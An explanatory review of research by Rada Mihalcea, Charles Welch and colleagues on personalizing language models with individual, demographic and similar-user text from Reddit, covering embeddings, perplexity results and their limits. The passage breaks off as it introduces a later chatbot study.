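# Rada Mihalcea and Charles Welch on Personalized and Demographic-Aware Language Models

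## Background: one model for many different speakers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Phone keyboards use language models to suggest words, and chatbots use them to write whole answers. Developers usually train a model on text from a very large number of people, so it works best for the writing habits most of them share and less well for anyone who writes differently. Personalization means fitting the model to one person instead. A demographic-aware model falls between the general and the personal model, and is fitted to groups the person belongs to, such as an age group or a country. Between 2020 and 2022, Rada Mihalcea, Charles Welch and colleagues at the University of Michigan used posts from the discussion site Reddit to test both ideas, along with a third that borrows text from people who write alike.

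Their standard example is the word "health". Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, compared two Reddit users. User A wrote "doctors think this is bad for her health", and user B wrote "it is usually bad for your health". The two sentences are close to interchangeable. But when the researchers used each person's whole posting history to compute which words lie nearest to "health", the lists had nothing in common:

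| Whose text | Five words nearest to "health" |
|---|---|
| User A | preventative, insurance, reform, medical, education |
| User B | professional, mental, conduct, experiences, online |
| Everyone | medical, preventative, insurance, safety, healthcare |

User A tends to write about preventative care and insurance, and user B about experiences that affect people's mental health. Three of A's five words also appear in the list for all users, but none of B's do. For this word, a model built on the pooled text would presumably work tolerably for A and rather badly for B. The word was hand-picked, so the example is weak evidence of how many words or people behave this way.

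Some evidence suggested that the problem was wider. The same paper cites earlier findings that software for labelling parts of speech made more errors on text by younger people and ethnic minorities, and that programs for guessing a writer's location worked best for men over 40. *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people with atypical writing styles could gain most from personalization.

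### From private messages to Reddit

Mihalcea, a professor of computer science, joined the University of Michigan in 2013 and directs its AI laboratory, according to the university's notice *Rada Mihalcea elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences*. Welch was Mihalcea's doctoral student and is now an assistant professor at McMaster University in Canada. Jonathan Kummerfeld and Verónica Pérez-Rosas, then researchers at Michigan, helped advise Welch's doctoral work and co-wrote all the main papers. Chenxi Gu and Welch were joint first authors of the 2022 paper.

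The project draws partly on work that predates Welch's involvement. In *Demographic-aware word associations*, Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea (2017) studied how gender and location affect the words people associate with a given word. Given "stack", for instance, one person may think of books and another of pancakes.

The research also grew out of a 2019 study of private messages, *Learning from Personal Longitudinal Dialog Data*, in which Welch, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues analysed the message histories of eight volunteers, about 1.3 million messages in all. The volunteers ran the researchers' code on their own computers and sent back only aggregate statistics, not the messages themselves. The first task was to predict a person's next message from the previous four. The options were the person's five most common messages (such as "yes" and "haha") and "other". The second task was to predict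 how long a reply would take, in four bands from under 90 seconds to more than a day.

The researchers trained each model twice, once on the person's own history and once on messages from the other volunteers, and tested both versions on the same messages. The personal version predicted the category of the next message correctly 48.3% of the time, and the general version 39.0%. Always guessing the most common category would have scored 32.5%. The gap was smaller for response time, where the personal version scored 73.4%, the general version 70.5%, and the constant guess 65.8%.

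These are averages over very few people (two of the eight had too few common messages for the first task). The general version also had a sample of other people's messages the same size as the personal history, so the result shows that a person's own messages are more useful than the same amount of text from others. A keyboard maker has to choose between a little personal text and a very large amount of text from everyone, and the result doesn't show which works better.

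A companion study, *Look Who's Talking* (Welch, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2019), used nearly half a million messages that one of the researchers had exchanged with 104 people over five years. The aim was to infer whether each person was a relative, romantic partner, classmate or co-worker, whether they were of the same gender or from the same country as the researcher, and whether they were older or younger. Adding features such as the time and frequency of messages improved on the message text alone by 9 to 14%.

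Welch's dissertation, *Leveraging Longitudinal Data for Personalized Prediction and Word Representations* (2021), which Mihalcea supervised, connects these studies to later work. It moves from people with years of messages to people about whom almost nothing is on record, and from private messages to Reddit, where the text is public and some users have written millions of words. But people write differently in public, under a pseudonym, than they do to friends, and Welch lists the difference between the two settings as a topic for future study.

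### How a word becomes a list of numbers

To compare how two people use a word, the researchers had to turn usage into numbers. They did it with word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from the words that appear near it. The 2020 papers used lists of 100 numbers and computed them with variants of skip-gram, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. The basic version works like this:

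1. Give every word in the vocabulary a list of 100 arbitrary numbers.
2. Go through the text word by word, and pair each word with every word up to five positions away. In user A's sentence, "health" pairs with "this", "is", "bad", "for" and "her".
3. For each pair, use the first word's list to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary, that is, a guess at which word is the neighbour.
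4. Compare the guess with the real neighbour, and adjust the numbers slightly so that the real neighbour would get a higher probability next time.
5. Repeat over the whole collection of text.

In symbols, step 3 gives the neighbour c of a word w the probability

p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_j exp(u_j · v_w)

where v_w is the embedding of w, u_c is a second list of numbers that stands for c in its role as a neighbour, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 503,000 words, as in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, that sum is expensive, and the researchers used a cheaper, tree-shaped calculation in its place.

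Without anyone supplying definitions, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists, because similar lists produce similar guesses. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in 100-dimensional space, and a word's nearest neighbours are the words with the highest cosine. "Health" ends up close to "insurance" because of thousands of other posts, not because of User A's one sentence.

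A word's embedding is generic if it is trained on everyone's text together and personal if it is trained on one person's text, so each person has a separate personal embedding for every word.

### From embeddings to predictions

Skip-gram ignores word order, so it cannot write or complete a sentence. The researchers used the AWD-LSTM for that, a recurrent neural network that Stephen Merity and colleagues had published in 2018. It processes text one word at a time, combining the embedding of the current word with an internal state that carries information from the earlier words, and produces a probability for every word that might come next. The embedding of "health" therefore affects the prediction of whatever follows "health", and a personal embedding can improve that prediction.

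The embeddings are trained on far more text than the network, which is slower to train. If training the network also updates the embeddings, only those for words in its smaller training set change, and they no longer match the rest. In experiments on news text and several other kinds of writing, Welch found that it worked best to start from embeddings trained on the same kind of text and freeze them. The benefit came mainly from rare words.

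These networks are tiny by current standards, and one of them trains in a day on a single graphics processor. Today's large language models are transformers, which relate each word directly to all the earlier words in the input, and they learn from far more text. They can also adapt to a person without retraining if the prompt contains some of that person's writing or a description of them. The Michigan researchers decided against using early transformers, partly because of the cost, and cited one that took two weeks and about $25,000 to train. They also noted that fine-tuning such models on little data gave erratic results. Welch thought the findings might carry over to transformers but called this an open question.

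Others soon tried a transformer. *Human Language Modeling* (2022) starts from much the same complaint, that ordinary language models treat texts as if no particular person had written them. It presents a transformer that links each user's messages together, trained on about 100,000 social media users. In Welch's view, size alone has not solved the problem either. May, Flek and Welch (2024) write in *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements* that large language models still tend to produce output that conforms to majority opinion. This concerns views more than word choice, but it is closely related to the worry about user B.

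### Perplexity

Most of the results in this line of work are perplexities. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To compute it, run the model over text that played no part in its training, note the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next, and average these probabilities in the way suited to quantities that multiply:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

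A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/64 has a perplexity of 64, the same as picking at random among 64 equally likely words. A model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/16 and the next 1/256 also has a perplexity of 64, because the two probabilities multiply to 1/4,096, whose square root is 1/64. A few correct words with very low probabilities can therefore offset many good predictions.

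Perplexities from different experiments are not comparable. Researchers usually replace rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, and the more words they replace, the easier the text is to predict. In Welch's dissertation, one set of results has lower perplexities than the others largely because the cut-off for rare words was higher. The meaningful comparison is between two models tested on the same text with the same vocabulary.

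### The new-user problem

The obvious way to personalize a trained language model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on only a smaller, chosen set of text, here one person's posts. The procedure is the same as in the original training (predict a word, compare it with the actual word, adjust the model).

Welch, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Similar Users for Personalized Language Modeling with Limited Data*, measured how much personalization helps for people who have written little. They trained a model on 100 prolific Reddit users and tested it on 50 others, where its average perplexity was 67.6. They then fine-tuned it separately for each of the 50 on 2,000 tokens of that person's text (a token is a word or a punctuation mark). Perplexity fell to 64.3, which means the typical probability of the correct word rose by about 5%, a modest gain.

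With so little text, fine-tuning can also make the model worse. A few pages are not enough to set a network's millions of adjustable numbers reliably, so the model overfits, learning accidental features of those pages that do not recur in the person's later writing. *Personalizing Universal Recurrent Neural Network Language Model with User Characteristic Features* (2015) shows this by comparing a recurrent network adapted to personal text with a general network given a description of the user as an extra input. As the amount of personal text shrank, perplexity rose much faster for the adapted network.

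Personal embeddings need even more text. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* tests user-specific models on 100 people with an average of 3.2 million tokens each, 1,600 times what the newcomers in the 2022 work had. The personal embeddings in the other 2020 paper have a vocabulary of 177,000 words. Someone who has written 2,000 tokens can have used at most 2,000 of those words, so there would be nothing personal to learn about nearly all of them. Personalization therefore works best for heavy users of a platform, and new users get the generic model.

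Large language models have not solved the shortage of data from individual users. *PersonalLLM* (2024), which personalizes a chatbot's answers through the prompt, describes lack of data as a central challenge because most users give far too little feedback to adapt a model. It partly addresses this by looking up similar users, though the 1,000 users in its test are simulated.

The Michigan researchers tried three approaches, depending on how much they knew about the person. For someone who had written a great deal, they used that person's own text. For someone who had written little but had mentioned their age, gender, location or religion, they used text by other people in the same groups. When they had only a short writing sample and no such facts, they used text by existing users who write in a similar way.

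## Modelling the words of individuals and demographic groups

In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch and colleagues measured how useful a person's own text is by studying the 100 most active users in a collection of Reddit posts, excluding accounts that appeared to be automated. Each user had written at least 49,000 posts, and together they had posted in about 3,600 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums).

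### Adding a personal embedding to a generic one

Skip-gram starts from arbitrary numbers, so 100 separately trained sets of embeddings would not have been comparable. The researchers instead trained them all together, adapting a method that David Bamman and colleagues had used in 2014 to compare US states. Garimella and colleagues recount that, with that method, "wicked" was closest to "evil" in Kansas and to "super" in Massachusetts.

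In the Reddit version, every word has one generic embedding and 100 personal ones, one per user. Before guessing a neighbour of word w in a post by user s, the model adds two of them:

v_w + d_(w,s)

Here v_w is the generic embedding, and d_(w,s) is the personal embedding, which captures how s departs from common usage. The sum replaces v_w in the skip-gram formula.

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 100, and "health" had only two possible neighbours, "insurance" and "mental". As neighbours, "insurance" has the list (1, 0) and "mental" has the list (0, 1).

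- The generic embedding of "health" is (2, 1). "Insurance" scores 2 and "mental" scores 1, which the formula turns into probabilities of 73% and 27%.
- User A's personal embedding is (1, −1). The sum is (3, 0), and the probability of "insurance" rises to 95%.
- User B's personal embedding is (−1, 1). The sum is (1, 2), and the probability of "insurance" falls to 27%.

When A writes "health insurance", training adjusts the generic embedding and A's personal one in the same direction and leaves B's unchanged. Over many posts, the generic embedding comes to hold the usage people share, and the personal ones hold the differences. The researchers also penalised large numbers in training, which should keep a personal embedding small when its owner rarely writes the word.

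The language model receives the generic and personal embeddings side by side, as 200 numbers, and learns how to combine them. For comparison, the researchers also tried a user vector, a single list of numbers that represents the person and stays the same for every word.

| Input to the language model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Generic embedding | 65.53 |
| Generic embedding, doubled in size | 64.21 |
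| Generic embedding and user vector | 66.70 |
| Generic and personal embeddings | 62.43 |

Personal embeddings lower perplexity by 3.10 points, or 4.7%. But they also double the size of the input, which may itself improve prediction. Doubling the generic embedding lowers perplexity by 1.32 points, so size could account for about 43% of the gain. Personal embeddings still improve on the larger generic model by 2.8%, which is statistically significant but small.

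The user vector didn't help, although other researchers had used such vectors successfully for tasks like detecting sarcasm. The vector identifies the writer but contains no information about particular words.

### Which words vary most

To find the words that people use in the most personal ways, the researchers ranked each user's words by the distance between the generic and personal embeddings and examined the top 5,000. Function words (those with a mainly grammatical role) became more common towards the top of the ranking, as did nouns, adjectives, and words about space and time, thinking and social life. In the dissertation, Welch adds that the function words appearing there most often were "become", "near" and "minus". "Near" can refer to physical distance or to a judgement, as in "nowhere near", and people may differ in which use they favour.

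The researchers expected personal embeddings to help most in predicting these kinds of words, but for the most part they didn't. Perplexity fell by 11% on words about perception and 6% on words about emotion, neither of which had stood out in the ranking. It fell by 4% on social words, less than 2% on function words, and hardly at all on words about thinking or about space and time. A likely reason is that the personal embedding of "near" enters the network only after the person has written "near", so it can help predict the next word but does little to help predict "near" itself.

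### Finding groups in what people write about themselves

To model the words of people who had written less, the researchers needed to know those people's demographic groups. Reddit profiles have no fields for age, gender, location or religion, so in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* Welch and colleagues searched the posts for statements in which people disclosed these details about themselves.

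They began by reading 132 statements with openings such as "i am a". About a third clearly gave an age, religion, gender, occupation or location. Another third were hard to classify ("i am a big guy"), and the rest concerned things that few people mentioned, such as diets. The researchers dropped occupation, because people describe their jobs in too many ways, and wrote search rules for the other four:

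| Attribute | What the rules looked for | Values | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | "i am", a number, "years old" | younger or older, split at 30 | 96% |
| Gender | references to oneself as a "man", "guy", "woman", "gal" and so on | male, female | 94% |
| Location | a place after "i am from" or "i live in" | USA, Canada, UK, Europe, Asia, Oceania | 94% |
| Religion | "i am" followed by a religious label | Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, non-religious | 78% |

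The researchers removed users who contradicted themselves by claiming two religions, or two ages further apart than the number of years the collection covered. For users who used both male and female terms, the researchers kept the more common label if the other made up less than a fifth of the mentions. The rules have no label for people who are neither male nor female.

The researchers measured accuracy by reading and hand-labelling the matching posts of 100 users. The accuracies therefore show how often the rules' labels matched a human reader's labels for the same posts, but not whether the posts were true. The religion labels were the least accurate, with more than a fifth wrong by this standard.

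Of 13.2 million Reddit users, 61,627 had revealed at least two of the four attributes. Attributes they had not revealed were marked "unknown", as location was for 83% of these users, age for 53%, religion for 34% and gender for 10%. A separate set of 354 users had revealed all four.

### Demographic vectors and demographic matrices

The researchers tried two ways of using these labels. A demographic vector is a single list of numbers for a value such as "female", whatever the word. For a word w by a writer of age a, gender g, location l and religion r, the model adds five lists:

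v_w + c_a + c_g + c_l + c_r

This adds few parameters, since 19 vectors cover every value, including the unknowns. But skip-gram scores a possible neighbour j by taking the dot product of its vector u_j with this sum, so the age part of the score, u_j · c_a, is the same for every word w. A vector for "younger" can therefore capture that younger people mention some words more often, but not that they use "health" differently from older people.

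A demographic matrix removes the limit by giving each value a full set of word embeddings. The researchers trained the four attributes separately. For age, the sum is

v_w + m_(w,a)

where m_(w,a) is what age group a adds to the word w in particular. The language model then receives one generic embedding and four demographic ones side by side, 500 numbers in all. This is what "compositional" means in the title. The 19 values combine into 378 possible profiles, many of them far too rare to train on directly, and the model assembles each profile from its parts.

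The researchers trained the language model on 50,000 posts and tested it on both sets of users:

| Input to the language model | Two or more attributes known | All four known |
|---|---|---|
| Generic embedding, matched in size | 115.8 | 112.6 |
| Demographic vectors | 116.7 | 113.0 |
| Age matrices only | 109.4 | 110.3 |
| Gender matrices only | 109.4 | 109.9 |
| Location matrices only | 109.7 | 112.9 |
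| Religion matrices only | 110.9 | 112.0 |
| All four kinds of matrices | 107.7 | 109.1 |

The vectors failed again, but using all four kinds of matrices lowered perplexity in the larger set by 7%. Age or gender alone produced about four-fifths of that reduction. Enlarging the generic embedding from 100 to 500 numbers made almost no difference (116.0 against 115.8), so size doesn't explain the improvement this time.

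The location result is odd, though. Location matrices lowered perplexity by about 5% in a set where five out of six users had no known location. Among the 354 users whose location was known, they brought no gain at all, and all four kinds of matrices together brought only 3%. So much of the improvement in the larger set probably comes from the "unknown" embeddings. The researchers suggest that leaving out one fact while sharing others may itself be informative about how a person writes. It could also be that an embedding trained on most of the users acts as a useful second generic one. The 354 are a small and unusually open group, but 3% looks like the safer estimate of what it was worth to know these facts about a person. (How the gains differed between groups is a question of fairness, and comes later.)

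### Individuals compared with groups

The researchers also ran both methods on the 100 prolific users. Generic embeddings had a perplexity of 63.94, demographic matrices 61.80, and personal embeddings (which they call "user matrices" here) 61.69. On these numbers, knowing someone's groups appears to reduce perplexity 95% as much as having millions of words of their writing.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the personal embeddings learned from an average of 3.2 million tokens per person, while the demographic matrices drew on a pool of 1,400 million. The near-tie shows that a very large amount of loosely relevant text can match a much smaller amount of highly relevant text, but not which would perform better with equal amounts. The researchers call the relation between quantity, similarity and performance an open question. Because the results are averaged over 100 people, they also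 don't show whether the same people benefited from both methods. The researchers didn't report a model that used both kinds of embedding together, which would have shown whether they capture the same differences.

In later experiments with larger models, though on other tasks, modelling individuals mostly worked better than modelling demographic groups. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3, an open large language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict how particular people would rate a text for qualities such as offensiveness or politeness. They used about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people. Alongside the text, the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both. For new texts rated by people already in the training data, the demographic facts improved predictions a little, the ID number improved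 them much more, and using both was no better than using the ID number alone.

The demographic facts helped very little with people who were new to the model. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier improvement mainly to raters whose combination of attributes was unique and so identified them individually. This is less of a risk in the Reddit data, where tens of thousands of users share at most 378 profiles. The finding also concerns ratings rather than word use, and two groups can write about different things but still rate the same comment alike.

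Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, got a more mixed result. They took the transformer from *Human Language Modeling*, which adapts to each author's earlier messages, and trained a second version to also predict the author's age or openness (a personality trait). Adding this group information improved the model's estimates of age and openness but made it worse at classifying a single text, for instance by the author's stance on an issue.

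### What comes to mind

The Reddit results so far all concern predicting the next word in a post, but the embeddings were also tested on word associations from people recruited elsewhere. For the 2017 study, Garimella and colleagues paid crowd workers in India and the United States to give the first word that came to mind for each of 286 prompts. After removing people who failed simple checks, such as naming the colour of the sky, they had 176,097 answers, from which they drew a set balanced by country and gender. Men most often answered "water" to the prompt "bath", while American women answered "bubble" and Indian women "soap".

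People's answers predicted their country far better than their gender. The researchers counted each answer as a vote for the group in which it was more common. Each person's votes identified their country 94% of the time but their gender only 56% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers had chosen about two-thirds of the prompts because bloggers from the two countries, or of the two genders, used them differently. The remaining prompts, from a standard list published in 1910, gave 94% for country and 60% for gender, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the result.

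In 2020 Welch and colleagues tested their embeddings on the same answers, split into eight groups by gender, country and age. Their main measure, "best", is based on the word whose embedding is nearest to the prompt. It is the number of people who gave that word divided by the number who gave the most popular answer. If the prompt is "cat" and 40 people answer "dog" while 20 answer "mouse", a model whose nearest word is "mouse" scores 0.5.

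Generic embeddings averaged 0.191. Age-specific embeddings averaged 0.197, and adding gender raised the score to 0.198. Adding location lowered it to 0.176, below the generic score, but slightly raised the share of people whose answer was among the three nearest words, from 0.199 to 0.203.

Location does surprisingly badly on the first measure, given how much the 2017 answers differ by country. The Reddit data is probably the reason. Only about 10% of the users with two or more known attributes had said they were in the United States. Fewer than 1% were in Asia, and the researchers had too few Indian users to separate them from the rest of that region. The location embeddings were therefore based on much less text than those for age or gender.

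The 2020 embeddings also scored far higher than the models from the 2017 study, with the "best" score for American respondents rising from 0.03 to 0.19. Demographics can't explain this improvement, because the generic Reddit embeddings scored 0.21 on the same test. Training data is the more obvious explanation, since the earlier models had learned from 67.6 million tokens of blog posts, about a twentieth of the Reddit pool. When Garimella and colleagues had earlier trained one of their own models on a larger, less balanced set of blogs, its American score rose from 0.03 to 0.13.

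### One platform, self-description and topic

Apart from the association answers, all of this evidence comes from English posts on Reddit, where the users in the sample were mostly young, male, non-religious and American. The demographic results are based on the roughly 0.5% of users who had revealed at least two facts about themselves in a form the rules could recognise. People who avoid such statements may write differently, and a real system would have no demographic information about them.

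A deeper problem is that the embeddings mix topic with style. The nearest neighbours of "health" included "regen" and "mana" among younger users, and "care", "reform" and "insurance" among older users. "Regen" and "mana" come from video games, where "health" is a number that falls when a character is hit. The lists may show only that younger Reddit users talk more about games.

There is direct evidence that gender differences in word usage reflect topic more than meaning. Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea (2023), in *Reflection of Demographic Background on Word Usage*, trained classifiers to tell which group had written a blog passage containing a given word. Using topics drawn from the five words on either side, the classifiers identified the writer's gender 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. With 100 words on either side, accuracy rose to 71%. The researchers concluded that men and women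 don't use the word in markedly different senses, and that the passage's topic reveals the writer's gender. For location, by contrast, the five nearest words on each side worked best, which suggests differences in meaning.

The distinction between style and topic may not matter much for a phone keyboard, since a person's favourite topics are worth predicting too. But a model that has learned someone's topics will help less when the person writes about something new. Welch proposes testing personal models on subreddits left out of their training data, where any remaining gain would be more likely to come from style.

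## What to use when a person has written little

For people with only a short writing sample, Welch and colleagues used data from "anchor users", existing users who write similarly.

The researchers ran the experiment at two scales. In the smaller, 50 new users could draw on 100 anchors with 200,000 training tokens each. In the larger, 100 new users could draw on 10,000 anchors with 2,000 tokens each, so the anchors' text totaled 20 million tokens both times. Every new user had 2,000 tokens for training. But these "new" users had each written at least 60,000 tokens, most of which the researchers kept out of training. People who write that much may differ from those who post only a few times.

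### Who counts as a similar writer

The researchers compared three measures of similarity:

- **Authorship confusion.** Train a classifier to tell which anchor wrote a post, then give it the new user's posts. It can only answer with the name of an anchor, so every answer is wrong, but the anchors it names most often presumably write most like the new user.
- **User vectors.** Train a language model on all the anchors' text, with a list of 50 numbers for each anchor as an extra input. Then freeze the rest of the model and learn a list for the new user, which takes about two minutes. The cosine between two people's lists measures their similarity.
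- **Perplexity.** Fine-tune a copy of the language model for each anchor and see how well each copy predicts the new user's text.

The measures largely pick out different people as similar. User vectors had a correlation of 0.36 with authorship confusion and 0.28 with perplexity, while authorship confusion and perplexity were almost unrelated (0.07). As in the earlier experiments, user vectors did little to improve prediction. Giving the model a vector for each new user brought perplexity to 66.7, compared with 67.6 for the general model. But the vectors were a practical way to compare people.

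### Borrowing text or borrowing predictions

One way to use similar writers is to fine-tune the general model on their text, and then fine-tune it again on the new user's 2,000 tokens. The other is interpolation, a weighted average of the next-word probabilities of several models. It combines a model fine-tuned on the new user with models fine-tuned on individual anchors:

p(w) = η · p_new(w) + (1 − η) · Σ_i s_i · p_i(w)

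Here p_new is the new user's model, p_i is the model of anchor i, and s_i is that anchor's similarity to the new user, scaled so that the similarities add up to 1. The weight η sets how much the new user's own model counts.

Suppose the new user's model gives the word "Vegas" a probability of 0.02, and two anchors' models give it 0.10 and 0.05. The anchors' similarity weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and η is 0.7. The result is

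0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.014 + 0.024 = 0.038

which is nearly twice the original probability. If both anchors had given "Vegas" no chance at all, the result would still have been 0.014. So unhelpful anchors can cost a word at most 30% of its probability, while helpful ones can multiply it. That suits perplexity, which rises steeply when a correct word has a very low probability.

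### Results with 100 and 10,000 anchors

The table shows how each method changed perplexity compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the new user's text alone. A range means the result depended on the similarity measure.

| Anchors | Method | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100, with 200,000 tokens each | Fine-tune on 5 similar anchors first | +0.3 to +1.7 |
| 100, with 200,000 tokens each | Interpolate with 10 similar anchors | −2.2 to −2.4 |
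| 10,000, with 2,000 tokens each | Fine-tune on 10 random anchors first | +0.18 |
| 10,000, with 2,000 tokens each | Fine-tune on 10 similar anchors first | −0.35 |
| 10,000, with 2,000 tokens each | Fine-tune on 200 similar anchors first | −1.07 |
| 10,000, with 2,000 tokens each | Interpolate with 10 similar anchors | −0.69 |
| 10,000, with 6,000 tokens each | Interpolate with 10 similar anchors | −11.7 |

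With 100 anchors, the best interpolation lowered perplexity to about 61.9, from 64.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first on similar users made perplexity worse. A likely reason is that the general model had already learned from those users' text, so a second pass added little.

To test whether similar text helped, the researchers trained new models on only 2 million tokens each. Text from similar users worked better than the same amount of random text, especially with 20 or 30 anchors chosen by user vector. But the models trained on random text had an average perplexity of 111.0 after fine-tuning, compared with 64.3 for the model trained on all 20 million tokens, and choosing similar users fell far short of closing that gap.

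With 10,000 anchors, ordinary fine-tuning had a perplexity of 89.7. Fine-tuning first on similar users did help here, presumably because the larger pool contained closer matches. The gain from 200 similar users averaged 1.07 points but had a standard deviation of 1.55, so the method probably made predictions worse for a fair number of people. Interpolation gained more than fine-tuning when both used ten anchors, but using more than about ten did not improve it further.

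The last row is hard to interpret. Tripling the text per anchor made the gain from interpolation 17 times as large, and even a single anchor gave a gain of 8.9 points. Welch and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the similarity measure more accurate. They say the ordinary fine-tuned model also improved with the extra text, but they don't give its perplexity in this setting, so the 11.7 points can't be converted to a percentage.

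The best value of η, the weight on the person's own model, fell from 0.6 to 0.3 when the anchors had more text, so the strangers' models together counted for more than the person's own. The researchers used one value for everybody and left open how to choose it for each person. Someone with unusual habits would presumably need a higher value.

### Similarity or plain averaging

Averaging several language models often improves predictions, no matter whose writing they were trained on. The researchers tested randomly chosen anchors for fine-tuning but reported no such test for interpolation, so it isn't clear how much of interpolation's gain comes from similarity between users.

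Much of the gain seems not to depend on how similar the anchors are to the person. In the smaller experiment, the user-vector similarities were spread fairly evenly across the anchors, so interpolating with all 100 was close to taking a plain average. It still produced about 90% of the gain from the ten most similar anchors (2.06 points against 2.29). King and Cook (2020), in *Evaluating Approaches to Personalizing Language Models*, also lowered perplexity by averaging two general models of different types, neither trained on any of the person's text.

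Many of the words whose prediction improved most complete a fixed phrase, such as "Zealand", "Vegas", "Diego", "facto", "hominem" and "capita". The researchers argue that knowing a person's preferences helps to decide between "Hong Kong" and "Donkey Kong", or between units such as "mph" and "GHz". That is plausible for some of these words. But almost anyone who writes "ad" before a Latin word is about to write "hominem", so a model that gets this right more often has probably just learned more general English.

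The gains also look smaller when measured by how often the model's first guess is right, which is closer to what a keyboard user would notice. In the 6,000-token setting, perplexity fell by 11.7 points, but the first guess was right only half a percentage point more often. Interpolation had mostly raised the probabilities of correct words without making them the model's first guess.

Interpolation also takes a lot of computation and storage, because using ten anchors means running eleven models for every word and storing a model for each anchor. With user vectors, the system can at least pick ten anchors without running all 10,000 models. The perplexity measure took nearly 24 hours with 100 anchors, and the researchers couldn't use it with 10,000.

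### Similar users in large language models

Researchers have since applied the same idea to large language models, mostly to write in a person's style rather than to predict their next word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoPersona*, used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate product reviews for Amazon customers. Their system compares customers separately on several aspects, such as tone or concern with value for money, because two people may review alike in one respect but not another. Where a customer's history says little about an aspect, the system relies more on similar customers.

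The system scored highest on word overlap with the real reviews in five of six product categories and practically tied in the sixth. As in 2022, a few neighbours provided most of the benefit, but the customer's own reviews also mattered. On book reviews, removing the neighbours' descriptions and quotations lowered the overlap score from 0.395 to 0.382. Giving the model the customer's most recent reviews, instead of those that best matched the product, raised the score from 0.395 to 0.406, a gain almost as large as the loss from removing the neighbours' text.

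In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a personalized model is specific to one person. They studied adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that developers train on one person's history and add to an unchanged model. In a new person's adapter, 32 patterns learned from other people's adapters accounted for 54 to 68% of the adjustments, compared with under 1% for random patterns.

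They therefore built a system in which people share nearly everything, and each new person needs only eight numbers of their own instead of 4.19 million. On all six tasks they tried, it beat eight alternatives, including a method that merges the adapters of anchor users. Borrowing from others now takes much less computation than it did in 2022, because the system no longer runs a separate model for each anchor.

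### A person's own text or their group's

Personal embeddings and demographic matrices performed almost equally well, but that result didn't show whether a person's own text or text from similar people is more useful in equal amounts. King and Cook had tested this on blogs. They trained a general model on 19,290 bloggers and adapted it to ten others, aged 14 to 47, using between 100 and 100,000 tokens. The text used for adaptation came from the blogger, from people of the same age and gender, or from people chosen at random.

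The blogger's own text worked best at every amount and with all three adaptation methods they tried: further training, interpolation with equal weights, and priming, which means running the text through the network just before it makes a prediction. Priming changes only the network's internal state, not its trained numbers, much as adding a writing sample to a chatbot's prompt does today. Same-group text was better for priming than random text, so age and gender did carry some information.

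Ten prolific bloggers are a small sample, but the later work on ratings by Orlikowski and colleagues also favoured individual information over demographics.

Priming worked best for people with fewer than 10,000 tokens, a group that includes all the new users in the 2022 experiments. Welch leaves a comparison with priming to future work, so nobody knows whether priming a model with the same 2,000 tokens would have matched the gain from similar users. For a phone keyboard, the differences between methods are small compared with the effect of typing one letter. Whichever method the model used, the correct word was among the top three suggestions about 35% of the time before the blogger typed anything and about 70% after the first letter.

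### Predicting judgments

A person's word habits may be a poor guide to their opinions. In later work, Welch turned from predicting what people will write to predicting how they will judge a situation. For *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) used a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data contained 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters and another 3.6 million comments by the same people. The researchers gave a small language model a new conflict and some of a commenter's other comments, and had it predict that person's verdict.

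They also sorted the comments by what people had disclosed about themselves: demographics (age, gender and other statements of identity), experiences (hobbies, possessions and work), attitudes (opinions) and relationships (family and friends).

| Comments given to the model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| All | 65.9% | 55.9 |
| Five at random | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five most similar to the conflict | 71.4% | 62.6 |
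| Up to five, demographics only | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Up to five, attitudes only | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Up to five, experiences only | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Up to five, relationships only | 67.8% | 56.0 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because about 70% of all verdicts cleared the person who had posted. A model that always cleared the poster would be more accurate than most results in the table, but its F1 score, which weights both verdicts equally, would be only about 41.

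Five related comments worked best on both measures. Adding more made the predictions worse because each extra comment was less relevant than the one before. With 30 similar comments, accuracy fell to 68.8%.

The type of disclosure mattered much less. Demographics had the highest F1 of the four types and relationships the highest accuracy, but neither did much better than using no comments. The comparison is slightly uneven because between a third and a half of the commenters had fewer than five comments of a given type. Still, a person's comments about similar situations helped more than facts about who they were, and three-quarters of the most useful comments (those most similar to the conflict) didn't fit any of the four types.

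### Pleasing users

Chatbots have a different aim, which is to give answers that a person likes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether personalization helps with that by asking the people concerned. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated chatbot answers and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

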